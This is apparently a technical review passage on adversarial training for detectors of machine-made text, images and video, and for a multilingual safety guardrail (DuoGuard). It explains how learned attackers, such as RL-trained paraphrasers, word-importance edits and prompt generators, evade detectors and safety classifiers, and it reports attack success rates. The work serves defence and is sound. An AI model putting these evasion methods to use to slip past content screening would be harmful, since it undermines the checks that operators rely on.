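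One option is to treat the detector's output as a reward, as REINFORCE does. The attacker tries several rewrites and makes those with higher rewards more probable. Another is to train a network to predict which words matter most to the detector. A hand-written search then replaces those words. A third is to use a smooth approximation to the choice of words, such as the Gumbel-softmax trick.

### A paraphraser against a detector

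Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, chose the reward. Their attacker is a paraphraser, a language model that rewrites machine-written text, and their detector is a second language model. For training data they took 160,000 human-written web documents and had a third model, with frozen weights, continue the opening words of each. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The paraphraser rewrites a batch of machine-written texts.
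2. The detector gives each rewrite a probability $D$ of being human-written, which serves as the paraphraser's reward.
3. The paraphraser updates its weights by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method.
4. The detector trains on the human texts, the original machine texts and the paraphrases.

Hu and colleagues subtract the average reward to steady the noisy reward signal, as is usual with REINFORCE. They use PPO, which limits how much the paraphraser gains from one large update, and add a small reward for variety.

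With $x_h$ for human text, $x_m$ for machine text and $x_p$ for its paraphrase, the detector minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log D(x_h)] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(x_m))] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(x_p))]$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 because each human text comes with two machine texts.

The paraphraser's reward contains no term for meaning, so the paraphraser could in principle get a high reward for human-sounding text about something else. Hu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare the quality of rewrites from before and after training, and it rated the later ones higher. This is a fairly weak test, because the paraphraser started as a general-purpose model.

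They trained one detector for each of eight language models and tested them on news, encyclopaedia passages, stories and essays by non-native English speakers. The score in the table is the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen machine-written text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human-written one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Original machine text | RADAR's own paraphraser | GPT-3.5-Turbo as paraphraser |
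|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
| OpenAI's trained classifier | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| Log rank (a word statistic) | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| Entropy (a word statistic) | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 |

After paraphrasing, the log-rank detector ranks machine text as more human than human text. RADAR's score stays about the same, but it loses about five points on unparaphrased text. Some of that loss may be avoidable. For one of the eight models, raising $\lambda$ to 0.6 improved the score with and without paraphrasing, although Hu and colleagues measured this on the same test sets as their other results.

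The entropy row is odd because this statistic is useless on the original texts but works well on the output of RADAR's paraphraser. The paraphraser therefore seems to add a detectable trace. RADAR also detects its own paraphraser's output more easily than the originals. A paraphraser that had been trained to evade the finished detector would presumably avoid such a trace.

Neither paraphraser in the table is that kind of attacker. RADAR's own paraphraser learned alongside the detector, and GPT-3.5-Turbo followed a fixed instruction and never received the detector's scores. Hu and colleagues also tried repeated paraphrasing and a different paraphrasing model, and the detector withstood both. But in their acknowledgements they thank two people for supplying examples that weaken it.

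### Edits chosen by word importance

In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector against small edits instead of complete rewrites. Their method, GREATER, assumes an attacker who can submit texts and read the detector's answers but cannot access its weights, as with a commercial detection service.

The learned part of the attacker is a small network that gives every word an importance score. A word's true importance would be the size of the detector's gradient at that word, but the attacker can't compute this, so Li and colleagues use the gradient from an open model. Training is straightforward because the network predicts a number for each word rather than making discrete choices. A second term in the network's loss, which is low when the altered text fools the real detector, corrects for differences between the open model and the detector.

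A hand-written search then replaces the most important words with others of the same part of speech until the detector misclassifies the text, and restores any word that did not need replacing. Against an undefended detector, the attacker changed about 7% of the words. The attacker and the detector each update once per training step, and the detector minimises its loss on the original and altered texts together.

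The table gives attack success rates for some of the attacks that Li and colleagues tested, so lower numbers mean a more robust detector:

| Attack | Ordinary training | RADAR | GREATER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 70.58% | 2.08% | 3.45% |
| Mixed edits | 34.65% | 18.76% | 8.85% |
| Synonym substitution (TextFooler) | 72.29% | 14.46% | 6.11% |
| GREATER's own attacker | 96.58% | 71.04% | 46.08% |

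RADAR, which was trained on paraphrasing, resists it slightly better than GREATER does, but GREATER resists every other attack in the table better. Paraphrasing also had little effect on GREATER, although the attacker it trained with never rewrites a whole sentence. So robustness carries over between kinds of attack, at least when the attacks are ready-made.

The most worrying result is in the last row, where GREATER's own attacker still succeeds on nearly half of the texts. The other five attacks that search for weaknesses succeed on under 6% on average. Li and colleagues report an average of 5.53% over all attacks, which hides this difference. They also describe that average as 0.67 points better than the best earlier defence, but that defence's figure excludes the attacks that search for weaknesses, because its detector is a closed model. Leaving those attacks out for both, GREATER leads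 by 4.42 points.

GREATER's attacker queries the detector throughout its search, so it adapts to the detector on every text even if its importance network stays the same. This makes it a harder test than any Hu and colleagues ran. An attacker network trained further against the finished detector could do more damage, so 46% is best read as a lower limit on what a dedicated attacker would achieve.

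Training against a stronger attacker also produced a stronger detector. Li and colleagues measured the attacker's strength by how many times it could query the detector for each text. As they raised this limit from the lowest setting to the highest, the success rate of paraphrasing attacks fell from 10.80% to 3.45%. The choice of underlying language model matters at least as much. In one paraphrasing test, GREATER lowered the success rate from 81.99% to 1.73% with a large model, but only from 97.14% to 43.40% with a much smaller one.

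### Training with very few examples

Detectors usually train on thousands of labelled texts. In *Fight Poison with Poison*, Duan, Zhou and Li (2026) consider the case where only 32 to 256 are available. This might happen when a new language model appears, since a detector's owner would have few samples of the model's writing.

In the REACT method, the attacker rewrites whole passages to sound more human. It uses an off-the-shelf language model with fixed weights and changes only the guidance the model receives. The attacker keeps a pool of texts, which starts with the training examples and grows with every rewrite. A small stand-in detector, trained to copy the real detector's outputs, ranks the pool. The rewriting model then receives the most human-like text as a style to imitate and the most machine-like one as a style to avoid.

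Three people rated how human the texts seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. The rewrites averaged 3.56, compared with 3.73 for human-written texts and 2.99 for rewrites from a plain instruction.

The detector's loss has an extra term that keeps training stable with so few examples. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity between the detector's internal representations of a text and of its rewrite, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The extra term is

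$$\max(0,\; 0.9 - c) \;\text{ if the labels match,} \qquad \max(0,\; c - 0.3) \;\text{ if they differ.}$$

A machine-written text and the attacker's rewrite of it have the same label, so the detector learns to represent them similarly. During training, the attacker also rewrites the human texts, and these rewrites are labeled machine-written. The detector therefore can't rely on the topic and has to distinguish a human text from a machine's version of the same text.

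Duan and colleagues gave every trained detector the same underlying model and trained each one on three different samples of texts. On DetectRL, a collection of human and machine texts, the average accuracies were:

| Training examples | Ordinary training | RADAR | GREATER | REACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 86.08% | 87.76% | 90.17% | 99.46% |
| 64 | 99.43% | 99.06% | 99.12% | 99.82% |
| 128 | 95.54% | 98.70% | 99.48% | 99.74% |
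| 256 | 98.08% | 98.94% | 99.95% | 99.79% |

REACT leads by nine points with 32 training examples, but the gap nearly closes with 64, and GREATER is slightly ahead with 256. RADAR's average with 32 examples has a standard deviation of 12.5 points across the three runs, so its results depended heavily on which texts it trained on. Ordinary training also did worse with 128 examples than with 64, which can only be chance. DetectRL is evidently easy once a detector has trained on a few dozen texts.

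The methods differ more on RAID, a harder dataset. With 32 examples, REACT reached 79.30%, while GREATER reached 53.91%, little better than guessing. Fast DetectGPT, which computes a statistic from a language model's word probabilities and needs almost no training, reached 86.40%. REACT overtook it only at 128 examples.

The difference is larger when false alarms must be rare. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of human texts, REACT caught 33% of the machine texts after training on 32 examples from RAID, while Fast DetectGPT caught 70%. Averaged over four collections and all training sizes, REACT is ahead again, catching 81% compared with 76% for GREATER and 69% for RADAR.

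Duan and colleagues tested REACT's robustness with four ready-made attacks: filling in blanked-out words, paraphrasing, translating the text into German and back, and rewriting by a much larger language model given examples of human writing. Their average success rate against REACT was 10.04%. None of the four attacks learned from the finished detector, so it is unknown how REACT would do against one that did. The last attack resembles the one REACT trains on, which probably favours REACT.

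Their ablation contains a warning about weak training partners. The table gives average attack success rates on RAID:

| Training | 128 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.41% | 28.51% |
| Rewrites from a plain instruction | 61.78% | 61.65% |
| REACT | 16.97% | 20.07% |

Adversarial training with plain rewrites left the detector more vulnerable than no adversarial training. Perhaps the detector learned the style of these weak rewrites and treated its absence as a sign of human writing. On the other three collections, plain rewrites did help on average.

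Duan and colleagues also trained detectors on one collection and tested them on an unrelated one. REACT reached 86.60% accuracy and GREATER 51.63%. They report 35.40% for RADAR at all four training sizes, with no variation between samples. They attribute this to RADAR labeling nearly every input the same way, but that would produce about 50% accuracy on a balanced test, so the figure may come from an error. GREATER and REACT share an author, and nobody outside the group has yet compared the two.

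### Generating prompts for a safety classifier

The same scheme can train a detector whose classes are "safe" and "harmful". Companies place such classifiers, often called guardrails, in front of chatbots to screen what users write. Training data for them is plentiful in English but scarce in most other languages.

*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) presents DuoGuard, in which a generator writes harmful and harmless prompts in several languages and a safety classifier learns to tell them apart. *MrGuard* (2025), a paper on another multilingual guardrail, describes DuoGuard's training as reinforcement learning that updates the generator and classifier jointly over repeated rounds.

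The generator has more freedom than a paraphraser because it writes new prompts and doesn't have to preserve the meaning of an existing one. But its prompts must be labeled correctly, because if a prompt labeled harmful is actually harmless, the classifier learns from a mistake. Including harmless prompts in training keeps the classifier from learning to block everything.

Averaged over six benchmarks, DuoGuard had the highest F1 score in English, French, Spanish and German. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. DuoGuard beat LlamaGuard3, a guardrail with 8 billion weights, by over 10%, and guardrails with one or two billion weights by more than 30%. The smallest DuoGuard, with half a billion weights, scored between 71.9 and 74.9 depending on the language. Tripling its size added only about 1.4 points on average,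 so DuoGuard's lead probably comes more from the generated data than from the classifier's size.

These scores come from benchmark prompts that nobody had altered to get past DuoGuard. They are evidence that the generator produces useful training data, much as the Generative Adversarial Trainer's clearest gains were in clean accuracy. They don't measure how well the finished classifier would withstand a new generator.

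### Video from unfamiliar generators

Detectors of machine-made video do well on the generators they were trained on but much worse on new ones, even without an attacker. New generators appear every few months.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts*, trace detectors' difficulty with new generators to their reliance on features that identify the generators they were trained on. They froze an ordinary detector trained on clips from ten generators and fitted a linear classifier to its internal features, using five clips per generator. The classifier identified the right generator 73.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

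Their method, FORGE, uses an attacker to disturb those features during training. The obvious approach would be to disturb whatever reveals the generator most, but some of the same features also reveal that a clip is fake. The detector splits a clip into small patches, each with its own list of internal numbers. For every patch $i$, FORGE computes how strongly the patch affects the identification of the generator, $s_i^{\text{gen}}$, and how strongly it affects the real-or-fake decision, $s_i^{\text{det}}$. Both are sizes of gradients. The priority for disturbing the patch is

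$$s_i = s_i^{\text{gen}} - \alpha\, s_i^{\text{det}}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.75, one patch has values of 0.9 and 0.8, and another has values of 0.7 and 0.1. The first patch reveals more about the generator, but its priority is only 0.30. FORGE disturbs the second patch because its priority is higher, at about 0.63.

A small network learns to predict these priorities. In each training step, FORGE selects the 10% of patches with the highest predicted priorities and shifts their internal values in the direction that most changes the guess about the generator. The detector then trains on both the clean and disturbed versions, with a penalty when its outputs for the two differ. This attacker isn't designed to raise the detector's loss, so it belongs with the Meta Noise Generator among the teaching partners. It works entirely inside the detector and never produces an altered video.

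Zhou and colleagues tested FORGE on 29 sets of clips from outside its training data, each set from one generator. Eleven of these generators belong to the same families as generators in the training set, so the 18 others are the stricter test:

| Detector | Training generators | All 29 sets | 18 unrelated sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | 99.20% | 93.89% | 91.89% |
| Same detector, no attacker | 98.15% | 89.13% | 86.26% |
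| UNITE | 98.20% | 89.39% | 87.43% |

The attacker adds 4.8 points of accuracy on the 29 sets and 5.6 on the unrelated ones, so the benefit doesn't depend on the generators being related. FORGE's accuracy varies a lot between generators. It reached only 75.17% on clips from OpenAI's Sora 2 and 76.29% on clips from Qingying, compared with 92.00% for UNITE.

The ablations are better than most in this field because they include random disturbance:

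| What training disturbs | Accuracy on all 29 sets |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13% |
| A random tenth of the patches | 89.34% |
| Patches that most reveal the generator | 88.99% |
| FORGE's choice, without the penalty for differing answers | 91.92% |
| FORGE's choice, with the penalty | 93.89% |

Random perturbation hardly helps, and perturbing the features that reveal the generator is no better than doing nothing, so the gain depends on leaving the evidence of fakery intact. It is less clear that the learned network is necessary. For generated clips, FORGE already computes the exact priorities to train the network, and the reported ablations don't include a version that uses those priorities directly.

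All the real videos came from a single collection, so a detector might learn the look of that collection. Zhou and colleagues compressed real and generated clips in the same way for five of the sets, and FORGE still had an average AUROC between 0.88 and 0.90. This rules out the simplest version of the problem, a difference in compression.

Zhou and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD on the finished detector's internal features. Under PGD, its F1 was 0.501, about twice the 0.249 of the detector without FORGE but far below its 0.926 on unattacked clips. These attacks are fixed, and the researchers trained no attack network against the finished detector. The results are also hard to relate to a real threat, because someone who uploads a video controls the pixels and may be unable to produce a chosen change in the features.

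### Attack networks and image detectors

Learned attackers have been tested against detectors of machine-made images, but only ones without adversarial training. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* froze four published detectors and trained a separate attack network for each combination of a detector and one of five image generators.

Before the attack, the detectors caught 90.36% of the fake images on average. An attack network reduced this to 0.71% against the detector it had trained on. Two iterative gradient attacks, which search separately for each image, reduced it to 1.56% and 0.35%. The amortisation gap is therefore very small here, as expected when so many perturbations can fool an undefended detector.

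Transfer to other detectors was much less reliable. Detectors the network hadn't trained on still caught an average of 67.96% of its fakes, compared with 45.8% and 51.1% for the iterative attacks. Transfer also varied widely with direction. For one pair of detectors, the second caught only 6% of fakes when the attack was trained on the first, while the first caught 96% when the attack was trained on the second.

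Wang and Yu found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where a wide attack network transferred better than PGD. The difference may be partly because the attacks compared here weren't equally visible. The network's images stayed closer to the originals, averaging 0.95 on a standard similarity index where 1 means identical, compared with 0.83 for the iterative attack that transferred best. That attack also belongs to a family designed for transfer, unlike plain PGD.

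Transfer to new image generators worked better. A network trained on images from one generator could usually disguise images from the others, so it seems to exploit weaknesses of the detector more than quirks of the images. In one combination, however, the detector still caught 43% of the fakes.

JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploads, weakened both the detectors and the attack network. Compression alone cut detection from 90% to 55%. On the detector the network targeted, compression raised detection under the network's attack from less than 1% to 32%, but detection under the best iterative attack stayed below 1%. On other detectors, the network's attack lowered detection almost no further than compression alone did.

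The network's advantage is speed. It takes about 13 milliseconds per image, while the iterative attacks take 0.4 to 16 seconds, depending on the detector. Training takes a few hours, so the network saves time overall only after roughly 600 to 8,000 images. The study didn't test any of these attacks on an adversarially trained detector. In Wang and Yu's experiments, attack networks fell far behind PGD against adversarially trained models.

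### When adversarial training fails on a detector

*Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests ordinary adversarial training, with PGD as the fixed attack, on a popular family of image detectors. These detectors measure how well an image-generating model reconstructs an image. Models reconstruct machine-made images more accurately than real photographs, so a small error suggests that the image is machine-made. One such detector, DIRE, measures the error in the pixels. Another, LaRE², adds noise to a compressed version of the image and measures how well the model predicts that noise.

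Without adversarial training, a gradient attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced the accuracy of both detectors to nearly zero. The attack made the detectors classify fakes as real and real photographs as fake. The second is a realistic aim for someone who wants to discredit a genuine picture, so attackers can have a reason to perturb images of either class.

Adversarial training gave very different results for the two detectors. Each row is a detector that trained on real photographs and images from one generator:

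| Generator | DIRE, clean | DIRE, robust | LaRE², clean | LaRE², robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 64.4% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 23.1% |
| FLUX | 85.6% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 90.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 27.9% |
| VQDM | 76.4% | 3.4% | 75.5% | 38.5% |

DIRE lost clean accuracy and gained almost nothing. Jiang, Yi and colleagues describe LaRE² as modestly robust, with a much better result on FLUX. They explain the difference by comparing the features $\phi(x)$ that a detector computes before and after an attack:

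$$\rho = \frac{\|\phi(x_{\text{adv}}) - \phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}$$

For DIRE, the ratio $\rho$ is about 0.9. Reconstruction errors are small, so an imperceptible perturbation changes them by nearly their whole size and leaves the classifier little of the original signal. For LaRE², the ratio is lower, and it is lowest on FLUX, where adversarial training worked best.

That explains why a useful robust detector is hard to build on DIRE's features, but not why the accuracy is zero. Half of the test images are fake, so a detector that always answers "fake" has 50% robust accuracy under any attack. Adversarial training should favor even a constant detector over the one it produced, because a detector that gives both classes a probability of one half has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on every image, attacked or not, while one that the attack always fools has a worst-case loss above 0.69 on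 every image.

DIRE and three of the four LaRE² detectors are below 50%, so their training failed to find even a solution that ignores the image. The signal was weak, but the optimisation also went wrong. The attack used in training may have been weaker than the one used in the test, as it was for classifiers that were trained on FGSM and collapsed under PGD.

Jiang, Yi and colleagues tested the detectors with gradient attacks. They did not train an attack network, either for use in training the detectors or for testing the finished ones. Training with a learned attacker might have avoided the failed optimisation, but it could not have restored a signal that the perturbation erases. For LaRE² on FLUX, where 90.3% of answers survive, an attack network trained against the finished detector would be a more informative test.
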